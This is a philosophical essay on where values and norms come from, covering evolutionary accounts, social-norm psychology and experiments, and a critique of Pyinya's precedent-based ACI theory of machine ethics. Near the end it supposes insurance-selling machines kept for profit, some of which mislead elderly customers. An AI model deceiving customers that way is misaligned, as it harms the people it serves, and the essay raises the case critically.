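On the opposing answer, values are more literally stand-ins. Heylighen describes an organism's instinctive values as an internal representation of the demands that natural selection imposes, and a representation can be inaccurate. A taste that makes poison seem good to eat is wrong in a similar way to a fuel gauge that shows full when the tank is empty. Millikan's theory supports this, because it implies that a taste for sugar can fail to do what selection kept it for. By the same reasoning, sexual desire fails at one of its functions whenever a couple use contraception. Heylighen doesn't discuss contraception, but his account of the poisonous fruit seems to lead to the same conclusion.

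The comparison with a fuel gauge helps show where this answer goes wrong. A driver wants fuel and looks at the gauge only to find out how much there is. Natural selection doesn't want anything, and a couple who use contraception may not want as many descendants as possible. If they don't, their sexual desire hasn't misled anyone who wanted the offspring. An animal that eats the sweet poison, by contrast, suffers pain and loses everything else that its own evaluations favour. Its taste has failed by its other standards as well as by the standard of fitness, whereas contraception may fail only by the standard of fitness.

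A mechanism can fail at its function even though the person who has it has done nothing wrong. But what an agent finds rewarding is not always good for it. A gambler may find betting very rewarding and still believe, correctly, that he is ruining his life. If his values were simply his rewards, he could be mistaken about how to win but not about whether to gamble.

Having several evaluations makes this kind of mistake possible. The gambler can imagine losing his house, and his concern for his family can outweigh the appeal of the next bet. Heylighen's hierarchy allows such corrections, but the agents that evolved a reward for poison had only a single total to pursue. They were wrong to eat it by the standard of fitness, but nothing else in their reward function made survival a reason to stop. The bacterium climbing the decoy gradient has even less basis for correction, since it can't learn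 from finding no food.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that learning that a taste came from evolution gives nobody a reason to pursue fitness instead, but it doesn't show that the taste is worth acting on. He partly concedes this when he says that it is good to have many desires "though I'm a human who says so". Someone who doubts one of her values can test it only against her other values, which selection may also have shaped, or against what other people will accept.

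## Norms from shared social practice

Moving a rook diagonally in chess is a mistake because chess players hold one another to a rule against it, not because of anything in the rook or the player's biology. Some philosophers and psychologists think that an agent likewise has a notion of the right thing to do only if it belongs to a group whose members hold themselves and each other to shared standards. On their view, natural selection gave people at most the capacity to take part in such a group.

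The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Every known culture seems to have norms, but their content varies widely. Some groups cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in building houses and in communal rituals. Both live in much the same environment, so the difference probably comes from what people learn from one another.

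People can find it hard to break even a trivial norm. *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025) retells a story about the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who told his students to ask strangers on the subway for their seats. Most of the students couldn't do it. When Milgram tried, he struggled to get the words out, and after a passenger finally gave up a seat he felt as if he might die, though nobody had threatened him. A theory of the capacity for norms has to explain how people learn local rules, why they follow them without being forced to, and why they correct others.

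### Where the capacity comes from

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that humans inherit a psychological system specifically for norms. One part detects signs of a norm in other people's behaviour and infers the rule. Another part stores the rule, recognises when it applies, and makes the person want to follow it and to punish anyone who doesn't. Most of the system's contents are learned, so a child can pick up whatever rules her community has. She follows them for their own sake, as people do when they tip at a restaurant they will never visit again.

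Supporters of this theory usually explain the system by the cultural selection of norms. People tend to copy the majority and those with high status, so norms spread and persist within groups. Groups whose norms help them cooperate may outcompete their neighbours, and individuals who are good at learning norms will do better in such groups. But cultural selection need not produce good norms. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 model that if enough people punish those who deviate, punishment can sustain any behaviour, even one that is costly and helps nobody.

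The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises *shared intentionality*, the ability and desire to form goals and plans with others as a "we". On a recent version of his view, this ability built on an older one, the ability to work out how to reach one's own goals. A rat that has learned the layout of a maze can work out which turns lead to the food before it makes them, so it has something like the thought "if I want the food, I should turn left". Once our ancestors could share goals, they could also think "if we want the meat, we should stay together". The two abilities then evolved to fit each other as hunting in groups became more important.

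Hunters might need a shared "should" to coordinate. Suppose two foragers can each hunt or gather. If both hunt, each gets 10 units of food, but a lone hunter gets nothing. A gatherer gets 6 whatever the other does. They do best if both hunt, but hunting is the better bet for each only if the other is more than 60 per cent likely to hunt. If each thinks the chances are even, both will gather. A commitment to hunt together would raise the odds. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects that early hunters did not need norms, because they divided a kill on the spot and so had little reason to cheat. But these foragers may fail to hunt even though neither could gain by deserting a hunt the other had joined.

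Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, thinks that genes contribute much less. Children begin with abilities that many animals have, such as learning from reward and preferring what is familiar. A Victorian child might learn to stand when an adult entered the room because adults smiled at her when she did. With repetition, standing would become a habit and then pleasant in itself, without her needing to represent a rule. Explicit thought about what people ought to do comes later, and children build it from conversation with parents and friends. Heyes calls the result a "cognitive gadget" and compares it to reading, which is important in most societies but too recent for humans to have evolved a special mechanism for it. For her, cultural selection shapes how people think about rules as well as the rules themselves.

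Critics object that if this skill mattered so much for so long, selection should have favoured genes that made it easier to acquire. Heyes replies that people may have learned it from others so easily and reliably that such genes would have brought little benefit. She also compares the skill with fear. People notice snakes more readily than flowers, but she thinks they use the same process to learn about both.

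To decide between these theories, we would like to know whether children understand norms before experience could have taught them to. Understanding norms at an early age doesn't show this, because young children may already have had enough experience to learn them. Children who use words like "must" and "should" more often tend to have parents who do so too, which Heyes takes as evidence of cultural learning. But parents share genes with their children, so this correlation doesn't show which theory is right either.

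### Children who correct a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether small children treat the rules of a game as rules or only as what people usually do. In one invented game, "daxing", the player pushed a block across a board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as an accident. Then a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control version, Max tipped the board in the same way, but this was not a mistake, because the experimenter had presented pushing and tipping as equally good options and Max had said only that he was going to show the child something.

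The experimenters gave two tasks of each kind to 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. The three-year-olds protested more in normative language, such as "It does not go like this!", when tipping was a mistake. If the context had made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than 1 per cent of the time. The two-year-olds showed no reliable difference on this measure. When the researchers also counted plain commands such as "Take the stick!", children protested more at the mistake, and the effect did not clearly depend on age.

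In a follow-up, another 24 three-year-olds first built things with some blocks and then learned a game that used the same blocks. When Max started building, the children protested much more if he had said he was joining the game than if he had said he would rather build. They had learned the same rule in both cases, and seemed to understand that it applied to Max only if he was playing.

The children enforced the rule even though Max's mistake did not affect them. *The emergence of human prosociality* treats such enforcement as a sign of commitment to the group's ways, because people who only wanted to avoid punishment could follow the rule themselves and ignore what others did. Children also tend to talk about how "we" do things, according to *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, which fits Tomasello's view.

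The published version of *Rethinking Norm Psychology* contains a less demanding explanation. Children dislike surprises, and when a puppet departs from what an adult did, they expect to miss the approval or warm feeling that usually follows. They have also learned that "pushy words" such as "No!" and "must" tend to change what other people do. In some of these experiments, the child sees an adult perform the action only once, which is poor evidence of a norm.

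That last criticism has less force against the daxing experiment, in which the adult marked one action as a mistake. Familiarity alone can't explain the follow-up either, because the children had just been building with the blocks themselves. But the word "dax" may have led them to expect the game, so that building surprised them only when Max had said he would dax. A better test would use an action that is surprising but allowed, or one that is expected but wrong, such as cheating by a puppet that always cheats.

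Other critics doubt that games are the right test. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms. Someone who tips the board may not be playing the game of daxing at all, whereas someone who breaks a promise has still made one. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also question how much we can learn about early normative understanding from children's protests.

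Children's silence is also hard to interpret. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* reports that only 16 of 46 children aged three to six protested when an adult did something wrong, but 17 of the 30 who said nothing looked uncomfortable, uneasy or angry. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children of three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party and then heard someone recommend different ones. They switched more often when the speaker described what people in the group always do than when the speaker described a personal preference. It made no difference whether the speaker was an adult or a child, so the children weren't simply obeying adults. Still, they conformed to the norm only 28 per cent of the time.

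### Other apes, and paying to punish

If the capacity for norms is distinctively human, other apes should lack some of its components. From about 18 months, children often try to bring back a partner who stops cooperating, but chimpanzees usually don't. Chimpanzees also rarely punish on behalf of others. In the largest observational study of such behaviour, Suchak and colleagues (2016) found that outsiders intervened in 14 of 175 cases, and only 4 of those interventions were impartial.

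Chimpanzees conform in some ways. In the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, some groups crack nuts with stone tools, while neighbouring groups use wooden ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that females who move between groups adopt the local tool, even if it works less well than the one they used before. They may think of the local way as the right way to crack nuts, or they may just be copying influential members of the new group. Nobody has seen group members correct a newcomer the way the children corrected Max.

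Economists test people's willingness to enforce norms with public goods games. Suppose four strangers have 20 tokens each, and every token a player puts into a common pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, they each end up with 32. If one player keeps his tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, he ends up with 44 and they get 24 each. Now suppose players can spend one token to take three from someone else. If the three contributors spend five tokens between them, the free rider falls to 29 and would have done better to contribute. But each contributor would have more tokens if she left the punishing to the others.

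In real versions of this game, some people pay to punish low contributors. In related games, bystanders pay to punish even when they have lost nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2006) and Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues (2008) compared societies and found that how people punish varies considerably. An inherited norm system could explain this variation, because people would use it to enforce whatever norms their society had taught them, but Heyes's theory could explain it too.

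Behaviour outside the laboratory is harder to reconcile with an innate drive to punish. People who record their responses to norm violations in daily life mostly report gossiping about the offender or avoiding him. Anthropologists have also found that third parties rarely punish offenders in small-scale societies. Heyes suspects that players in experiments punish partly to please the experimenter, who is always watching. Some players punish even when they believe the offender will never find out, so she accepts that retribution can be a motive in its own right. But she points out that rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight, so the enjoyment of aggression needn't come from a system for norms.

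This evidence casts doubt on a special instinct for costly punishment. It does not rule out an inherited readiness to learn norms, since people could enforce norms by gossip instead.

### How punishment could change a mood

Punishment may have shaped feelings before anyone could think about rules. Anagnou and colleagues simulated this with populations that began with 100 agents and shared a limited supply of food. An agent with plenty of energy reproduces, and one that runs out dies. Each agent also has a mood, which changes at every step:

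new mood = β × (old mood + α × weighted sum of stimuli)

amount eaten = usual bite + *w* × mood

The stimuli include hunger, recent gains or losses of energy, and injuries from punishment. α sets how strongly they affect mood, and β sets how much of the mood carries over to the next step. Agents inherit the weights with occasional random changes, much as the earlier agents inherited their rewards. Selection therefore determines what puts an agent in a bad mood and how it then acts.

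In one condition, agents only competed for food. In the other, each agent could also see how much the previous ten had eaten. If one of them had eaten more than the observer tolerated, the observer took 0.6 units of energy from it and lost 0.06 units itself. Each condition had 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps.

Under competition, almost every population evolved to eat as much as possible. With punishment, populations settled at different levels of consumption, and the variance between their averages was 0.038, compared with 0.002 under competition. Anagnou and colleagues consider this partial arbitrariness a mark of real norms, because a norm could have been different in the same environment.

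The moods evolved differently too. Competing agents tended to eat more when they were hungry or losing energy. Where agents punished one another, they tended to eat less when they were losing energy, which could make sense because the loss could mean that others were punishing them for taking too much. The researchers tested the effect of mood by artificially improving every agent's mood for 200 steps at a time, and on average the agents ate more. Populations without punishment grew too large, exhausted their food and collapsed. Some populations with punishment avoided this, but they remained small because punishment wasted so much energy.

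Anagnou and colleagues call the new response a social preference. It makes agents eat with more restraint, but an unpunished agent that lost energy because food had run out would also tend to eat less. So the agent has an inner state, shaped by other agents' demands, that evaluates its situation, but it has no notion of having taken more than its share. The researchers also decided in advance that agents could punish others for eating too much but not for eating too little. The result fits Heyes's suggestion that genes made small changes to general-purpose mechanisms, though it doesn't show that human evolution happened this way.

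### What norms are for

The philosopher Allan Gibbard thinks the capacity for norms evolved because it helped people coordinate. On his account, to judge that an act makes sense is to accept norms that permit it. People work out which norms to accept by talking about what to do and how to feel, often in situations that are absent or imaginary. They tend to move towards agreement and then to act on what they have said, so their actions and feelings become coordinated. For example, an offender and the people he has angered can make peace more easily if he feels guilty about the same things that make them angry.

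Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. When Milgram asked for a seat on the subway, he seems to have been in the grip of a norm he did not fully accept, since he thought it was all right to ask but could hardly get the words out.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks norms began as a remedy for failures of altruism. Our ancestors cared about one another enough to live in groups, but not reliably enough to avoid frequent conflict. A rule about sharing food could make someone share when sympathy alone would not. Over thousands of years, groups tried out different rules, and the more successful rules spread. Kitcher therefore sees ethics as a kind of social technology that people invented and can still improve.

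Each account fits some norms better than others. Drivers need to agree on a side of the road even if they are all perfectly altruistic, so that rule is for coordination. A rule that makes a successful hunter share his meat looks more like a remedy for selfishness. Some norms may serve neither purpose, because in Boyd and Richerson's model punishment can sustain a useless rule as easily as a useful one. So a rule isn't necessarily useful just because a group enforces it.

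The social view would have a serious problem if the group could never be wrong, because someone who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it would then be mistaken by definition. Gibbard and Kitcher can both avoid this result, since neither has to equate what is right with what a group currently enforces. On Gibbard's account, a person who condemns slavery is expressing her own acceptance of norms that forbid it, not reporting what her neighbours accept. Kitcher can say that slavery is a terrible failure of altruism, whatever the slaveholders agree among themselves.

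### Whether social norms need simpler ones

On the social view, a bacterium cannot have a concept of the right thing. When *E. coli* swims towards the decoy, methyl-aspartate, a biologist may say that it has made a mistake, but no other bacterium holds it to a rule about where to swim. The cell also cannot distinguish what it is doing from what it ought to do. The three-year-olds could object to building in one context and accept it in another, but nothing in the bacterium's chemistry lets it make a similar distinction.

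In one species of *Bacillus*, cells that help build a shared protective film release toxins that harm cells that do not contribute, which is a punishment in a sense. Anagnou and colleagues count this as minimally normative because they define norms by how a group maintains a pattern of behaviour, not by what its members think. Their full definition also requires that the pattern could have been different in the same environment, which the toxins alone do not show. Even if this requirement were met, the bacteria would not understand that a rule had been broken or accuse one another of breaking it.

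Those who believe in simpler norms can reply that social norms could not exist without them. A punishment works only if it is bad for whoever receives it. The toxin is a punishment because a cell can be damaged, and a frown can correct a child because she already finds disapproval unpleasant. If things could be bad only because a group disapproved of them, it would be hard to see why anyone should mind the group's disapproval.

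A defender of the social view could answer that this is only a point about causes. Chess needs pieces, but the pieces don't have to obey any rules before people start to play. Pain and hunger might likewise make it possible to teach norms without being norms themselves. However, nothing can go better or worse for a chess piece, while a child can be corrected only if things can already go better or worse for her. Social practice therefore can't be the source of everything good and bad, although it may still be the source of obligations. A defender must also explain how a group's past corrections could determine what is right in a new case.

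The social view explains how a hungry child could come to think it wrong to take the last portion of food. Other people expect her to leave it for someone else and object when she takes it, and she eventually learns to make the same objection to herself.

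## Learning the right thing from histories that survived

As *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI* explains, Pyinya took the term "precedent" from the common law, in which judges often decide a new case by following earlier decisions in similar cases. Pyinya applied this practice to agents in general, including bacteria and machines. In this model, an agent acts rightly when it continues its precedent. Nobody has to explain what made the earlier actions right, just as a judge can follow decisions that nobody has summarised in a rule.

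Pyinya accepts Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be done from facts alone, but thinks an agent can still learn what is right from examples of doing right. For organisms, the examples come from natural selection. All of an organism's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, so Pyinya counts everything they did as right. A bacterium's ancestors swam towards nutrients and survived, so according to Pyinya, bacteria can learn from their ancestors' behaviour to follow nutrient gradients, although "learning" here mostly means inheriting the right genes.

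A machine has no ancestors, but people can give it human precedents. Pyinya imagines a machine that makes paperclips. Its operators first make paperclips themselves, using a remote-controlled robot that has to buy its materials or extract them legally. The machine learns from a recording of this work, so it picks up habits such as obeying the law along with how to bend wire. It then works on its own, and people periodically review its actions and keep the right ones as new precedents.

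*The Ethics of ACI* compares this machine with one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both might cooperate with people while they needed help. If the paperclip machine could manage without people, it would have no further reason to consider them. Pyinya hopes that the ACI machine would still respect human values, because filling the world with paperclips is a different action from making a few in the normal way, and only making a few has a precedent.

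### How to continue a history

Any history can continue in many ways, so Pyinya needs a rule to decide which continuation is most faithful. ACI uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. As Yudkowsky (2015) summarises it, the method includes every explanation a computer could work out, gives simpler explanations more weight at the start, and then adjusts the weights according to how well each explanation matches observation.

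An explanation here is a computer program that prints the data. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, and one that is *L* bits long has a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. Let *M*(*x*) be the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with *x*. If *A* is the data so far and *B* is a possible next stretch, then:

probability that *B* follows *A* = *M*(*AB*) ÷ *M*(*A*)

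Pyinya's definition turns this prediction into a theory of right action. If *A* is a precedent, the probability that *B* is the *right thing to do* equals the probability that *B* follows *A*.

*ACI#8* uses the sequence 0101010101 as an example of a precedent. Suppose that it records which of two water holes an animal visited on each of ten days, with 0 for the eastern one and 1 for the western one. To keep the sum short, suppose also that only two policies fit the record:

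- "Alternate" takes 12 bits to write and has a weight of 2^(−12).
- "Alternate for ten days, then always go west" takes 16 bits and has a weight of 2^(−16).

The first policy has 16 times the weight of the second. On day 11 the first leads east and the second leads west, so the probability that going east is right is 16 ÷ 17, or about 94 per cent. In the original version of ACI, the agent chooses among policies in proportion to their probabilities, so this animal would still go west about one time in 17.

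The lengths are invented, and real ones would depend on the programming language. A language with a short command for "from now on, go west" could reverse the answer. A long enough history makes the choice of language unimportant, but ten days isn't long enough. No computer can carry out the full method either, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will eventually print the right output. Pyinya accepts that real organisms and machines can only approximate ACI.

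### The bacterium's precedent

Under ACI, whether the cell in the decoy case acts rightly depends on what the precedent records. In the original version, it records the agent's perceptions and actions. For *E. coli*, the perceptions would be something like the states of its receptors, which methyl-aspartate affects much as aspartate does. The cell's ancestors kept running when their receptors registered a rise. A cell that climbs a gradient of methyl-aspartate responds in the same way to the same kind of perception, so it is following its precedent and acting rightly.

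*ACI#8* uses a broader record that includes the environment as well as the agent. It can therefore distinguish two policies that produced identical behaviour in the past:

- "Keep running when the receptors register a rise."
- "Keep running when the receptors register a rise in something edible."

If the ancestors met aspartate but never methyl-aspartate, both policies fit everything they did. The second policy is longer because it has to include a way to tell what is edible. If it is 4 bits longer, the numbers are the same as for the water holes, and climbing the decoy gradient has a 94 per cent probability of being right.

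This is a strange result for a theory about precedents that selection favored. Climbing helped the ancestors because it usually led to food, and Millikan can appeal to that fact when she says the circuit fails in the decoy gradient. Pyinya could reply that a future in which the cell climbs and finds nothing also departs from precedent, since the ancestors usually climbed and then fed. But a future in which the cell ignores a rise at its receptors departs from precedent too. ACI settles such conflicts by program length, and a policy's length is unrelated to whether it will feed the cell.

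The right thing to do could also change. If methyl-aspartate became common and chasing it were fatal, only cells that ignored it would leave descendants. Those descendants would inherit a precedent that favours the longer policy, so chasing methyl-aspartate would be wrong for them, even though it had been right for the cells that died from it.

### Goals and utilities

Most theories of rational action start with a goal, or with a utility function that scores how desirable outcomes are. Pyinya tries to derive both from the precedent. A goal is the future that is most likely to be right, and the utility of any future is the probability that it is right. *ACI#8* adds that utility depends on the past as well as the present, so the third apple in an hour is worth less than the first. The reward for getting an apple is the difference in value between two possible worlds that differ only in whether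 the agent gets the apple.

These definitions replaced an earlier attempt. Let *P*(π | *h*) be the probability that an agent with history *h* is following policy π. For a precedent *h*\* and a possible future world *w*, Pyinya originally proposed:

utility of *w* = −*D*[*P*(π | *h*\*) ‖ *P*(π | *w*)]

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero if the two match. The idea was that a good future would leave an observer with the same beliefs about the agent's policy as the precedent did. Pyinya withdrew the derivation because the post contained many errors, but didn't list them.

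One arises in the water hole example, because the divergence is infinite whenever the second distribution assigns zero probability to something that has positive probability under the first. After ten days, the animal may be following either policy. Whatever it does on day 11 will rule one of them out, so going east and going west both have a utility of minus infinity.

In the replacement post, Pyinya argues that an agent's goal is always the most probable continuation of its precedent. This seems to confuse how likely an action is with how likely it is to be right *if* the agent does it. Few people pull a drowning child out of a lake, so a record of ordinary good conduct makes a rescue improbable, but a rescue would almost certainly be right. Similarly, if both water holes were always full, any schedule of visits would work. But each ten-day schedule would have a probability of only 1 in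 1,024, so by the definition each would almost certainly be wrong.

Because several actions can be right at once, Pyinya inserts a judgement after each action in the record, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The utility of a future is then the probability that its judgement will be 1. But every judgement in a precedent is 1, so the simplest prediction is that the next one will be too, whatever the agent does. Pyinya's proof avoids this conclusion by assuming that the extra judgements subtract a fixed amount from the probability of each sequence, but in Solomonoff induction, adding a fixed number of bits to a program multiplies its weight by a fixed fraction. If we correct this, every future is equally likely to be right.

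Pyinya has since said that the older articles about ACI may contain many errors. Someone may find a better derivation, but it would still depend on the claim that the ancestors' survival shows that their actions were right.

### Whether survival certifies what the ancestors did

When a reader pointed out that extinctions have precedents too, Pyinya replied that extinct species left no genes in today's organisms, while every ancestor of a living organism managed to reproduce. This is true, but an ancestor needed only one offspring to meet that standard, and selection depends on how many offspring organisms leave. In the earlier example of a variant that was better at finding food, the ordinary type still made up 46 per cent of the population after 50 generations. The ancestors of these ordinary organisms had all reproduced, so under ACI their way of finding food counts as right even while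 selection is replacing it.

We also can't tell from an ancestor's survival which of the things it did helped it survive. One ancestor may have habitually scratched its left ear before its right. Another may have eaten a mildly poisonous berry, been ill for a day, and bred the next spring. Selection *of* these animals was not selection *for* everything they did. Even harmful traits can spread. When a bacterium divides, it copies all its genes together, so a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent will spread if it shares a cell with one that raises fitness by 10 per cent, because the cell still has an advantage of about 9 per cent.

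A slightly harmful mutation can also spread by luck. Suppose a population always contains 1,000 organisms, each with one parent. A new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually taking over. By a standard formula in population genetics, a new mutation that lowers fitness by 0.05 per cent has more than half that chance.

Chance removes good behaviour too. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that the probability that a new mutation with a small advantage survives is only about twice the advantage. A mutation that raises the average number of offspring from 1 to 1.01 will therefore be lost about 98 per cent of the time. Most of the risk comes in the early generations. The first organism with the mutation has about a 36 per cent chance of leaving no offspring, if the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution. Even if the same mutation arose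 separately in 100 organisms, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that every copy disappeared. So the fact that no survivor follows a policy doesn't show that it is worse than the policies survivors do follow.

Pyinya's rule also has the odd consequence that the verdict on an act can change after the act is over. Pyinya says nothing guarantees that an organism's behaviour during its own lifetime is right, so a bird may be wrong to eat the poisonous berry. If the bird later breeds, its descendants have to count the same act as right, although nothing about the berry or the bird's illness has changed.

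A weaker claim is much easier to defend. If an inherited tendency has affected reproduction in many organisms over many generations, and is still common, it probably didn't harm reproduction much in the environments where those organisms lived. This supports trusting a bacterium's general tendency to climb gradients of aspartate, but not everything its ancestors did.

### How much selection can record

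Information theory shows roughly how far the weaker claim extends. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a variant starts as a fraction *p* of the population and selection spreads it to everyone, the population gains log₂(1/*p*) bits. The better forager started at 1 per cent, so the population gained log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. That took roughly 100 generations, even with a large advantage of 10 per cent.

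The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated in 1961 that adaptive evolution accumulates about 0.29 bits of genetic information per generation. At one generation a year, that comes to roughly 100 million bits over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared. This is about 12 megabytes, or roughly the plain text of a dozen long novels.

For bacteria, the number of offspring limits how much information selection can provide. Each cell divides into two, so if the population stays the same size, half the cells must die without dividing. If selection alone determined which half, there would be one yes-or-no outcome for each cell, which is at most one bit per generation. Sex can raise the limit because it brings useful genes from different ancestors together. In an idealised model that the physicist David MacKay published in 2003, the number of bits a sexual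 population can gain in each generation is up to about the square root of its genome size, or about 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits.

These estimates measure different things and depend on strong assumptions, but all of them are small compared with the amount of behaviour in a life. The cell that Berg and Brown tracked started a new run every 1.1 seconds, so a cell that divides after an hour at that rate has made more than 3,000 runs. Selection provides at most one bit per generation, which is too little information to establish whether each run was right. It can only favour cells whose runs went well on average, and much of even that information is lost to chance.

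Pyinya concedes that genes are a compressed and incomplete memory of what happened to an organism's ancestors. But even an organism with a perfect recording of its ancestors' lives would not learn from their survival which of their actions had helped. People who train a machine can do better because they can judge its actions one at a time, provided they know which ones are right.

### Learning from survivors only

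Agents that die before reproducing leave no descendants, so a precedent contains no examples of fatal mistakes. According to Pyinya, an agent can learn from what the examples leave out. If no example includes going into a very cold place, the agent can learn to get away from cold.

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved a theorem that seems to rule out this kind of learning. He was studying how anyone could learn a language from correct sentences alone. His argument also applies to learning which berries to eat. Suppose there is an endless list of kinds of berry, and the true rule is either "eat only the first *n* kinds", for some number *n*, or "eat any kind". A learner sees examples of permitted berries, with every permitted kind turning up sooner or later, and revises its guess after each example. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the true rule.

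If the true rule is "eat any kind", a successful learner must settle on that guess after seeing only a limited number of kinds. But the same examples could have come from a rule that permits only those kinds. In that case the learner would have settled on the wrong rule, and no later example could correct it, because every permitted berry also fits "eat any kind". A more cautious learner that permits only the kinds it has already seen will never arrive at "eat any kind". So no method of learning works for every rule on the list. A single berry labelled as forbidden would rule out "eat any kind".

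Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi replied in 2007 that Gold's requirements were too strict. Gold's learner has to find exactly the right rule, whatever order the examples come in, even if an opponent arranges them to mislead it. Chater and Vitányi assumed instead that the examples come from a random process that a computer could simulate, and required only that the learner predict them well. They proved that the total error of a learner using Solomonoff induction would then stay below a limit that depends on the complexity of the process, however many examples it saw.

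The learner can use the gaps in the record because a missing example counts against a rule that would have made it likely. Suppose there are ten kinds of berry, and one rule permits all of them while another permits only five. A record of 20 meals contains only those five. If an animal followed the first rule and chose at random, the chance of its eating only those five would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. So even if the first rule starts with 16 times the weight of the second because it is shorter, the second ends up with about 65,000 times the weight of the first.

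This result helps Pyinya, because it means a record without failures can still be enough to learn from. But the absence of a behavior from the record is informative only if the ancestors had the chance to try it. A lineage that has always lived in the tropics has no examples of going into the cold, whether cold is deadly or harmless. Likewise, if *E. coli*'s ancestors never encountered methyl-aspartate, their failure to chase it is no evidence that chasing it is wrong.

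Pyinya argues that survivors can tell whether selection was at work. If every action had been acceptable, the precedent would probably be simple, such as one action repeated. A complicated precedent therefore suggests that some alternatives would have been wrong. But a leaf blown across a yard follows a complicated path, even though no other path would have been wrong. Complexity may come from the surroundings rather than from a standard the agent had to meet.

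A learner using Chater and Vitányi's method finds out which sentences people are likely to produce, including their common slips of the tongue. Applied to a lineage, the method would show what survivors are likely to do, including scratching their ears and occasionally eating a poisonous berry. Chater and Vitányi's theorem limits how often the learner will be surprised, but not how often it will be wrong about what is right.

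People can fill some of the gaps by watching others. In Pyinya's account, someone who sees other people die can work out that the same thing could happen to her, though it hasn't happened to her or to any of her ancestors before they had children. A bacterium can't do this, so its precedent contains only successes.

### Who certifies the examples

A commenter on Pyinya's first post about ACI objected that ACI is always backward-looking and so lacks foresight, which the commenter considered essential to ethics. The commenter also made the related objection that ACI depends on a "caretaker" to decide what the agent should learn from. If the caretaker is another AI, the same question arises about how it knows what is right, and so on without end.

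The charge about foresight is only partly fair. An agent whose ancestors stored food for the winter can predict that winter is coming, and Solomonoff induction is as good at predicting distant events as the data allow. But an agent can predict an outcome without knowing whether to want it. Pyinya thinks new ethics must come either from extending old ethics or from further selection. If nothing in the precedent resembles the outcome, the agent has to wait for selection, which works by removing those who chose badly.

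Pyinya answers that selection, whether natural or artificial, fills the caretaker's role. It works like a filter, so it requires no knowledge. Pyinya adds that the rival theory, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, has the same gap. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict its rewards and acts to maximize them, but the model assumes that something outside the agent has assigned those rewards. *The Ethics of ACI* accepts that ACI also relies on something outside the agent, its experiences, to determine what is right, and suggests that real examples may be more reliable than an invented reward function.

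That may well be true, since people often find it easier to behave well than to write down what good behaviour is. This is a reason to prefer examples once we have good ones, but it doesn't explain what makes them good. Natural selection stops the regress only in the sense that nobody is behind it making judgements, and a filter's output is right only if passing through the filter has something to do with being right. For example, a sieve separates fine sand from coarse, but whether the fine sand is good depends on what somebody wants to use it for.

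A farmer may breed only from the chickens that come when he calls, so every ancestor of his present flock came when he called. Bertrand Russell described a similar chicken, which learns to expect food from the farmer until the day he wrings its neck. Pyinya makes an exception for domesticated organisms, saying that people determine which of their behaviour is right. By that standard, the chicken is right to come even on the last day. It seems more natural to say that coming was good for the farmer and bad for the chicken. But if a chicken can survive the farmer's selection without having done what is good or right for it, we need a reason to think that surviving natural selection is different.

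A machine would face both filters at once. According to *ACI#5*, people and the environment together determine which of a machine's actions become precedents, and the machine does not distinguish between the two sources. People will abandon a machine that doesn't suit their values, and one that doesn't suit its environment will break down. Suppose a company runs a thousand machines that sell insurance and keeps those that make the most money. Some may do so by explaining the policies clearly, and others by misleading elderly customers. Both kinds survive, so the next machines' precedents will include both practices. If the company reviews each sale and discards the misleading ones, the precedents will be better, but only because the reviewers already knew that misleading people is wrong.

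*ACI#5* also proposes that older precedents should count for less, because the world changes. This is sensible, but it weakens the appeal to billions of years of successful ancestors. It is also hard to decide how quickly a precedent should lose weight. An agent that forgets quickly may drop an old rule against something dangerous but rare, while one that forgets slowly may keep rules that no longer help. *ACI#5* ties the rate to how fast the environment and the agent are changing. But change doesn't make all precedents equally out of date, and an agent would have to know which still apply.

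### Whether the examples already contain an "ought"

Pyinya's way around Hume's gap starts from examples of right actions. Someone who knows that certain past actions were right, and that a new action is like them in every way that matters, can conclude that the new action is right. Hume would not object, because one of the premises is already a claim about what was right. The question is how a fact about survival could supply that premise.

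The formal version of ACI has no way to check whether the behaviour an agent learns from was right. Pyinya defines a judgement function that assigns 1 to a history of doing the right thing and 0 to any other. A precedent is a history to which the function has assigned 1 throughout, and the agent uses Solomonoff induction to extrapolate from it. If someone gave an ACI agent the record of a successful burglar's career with every entry marked 1, the agent would work out how to continue burgling, using the same formula and with the same confidence as if the record were of making paperclips.

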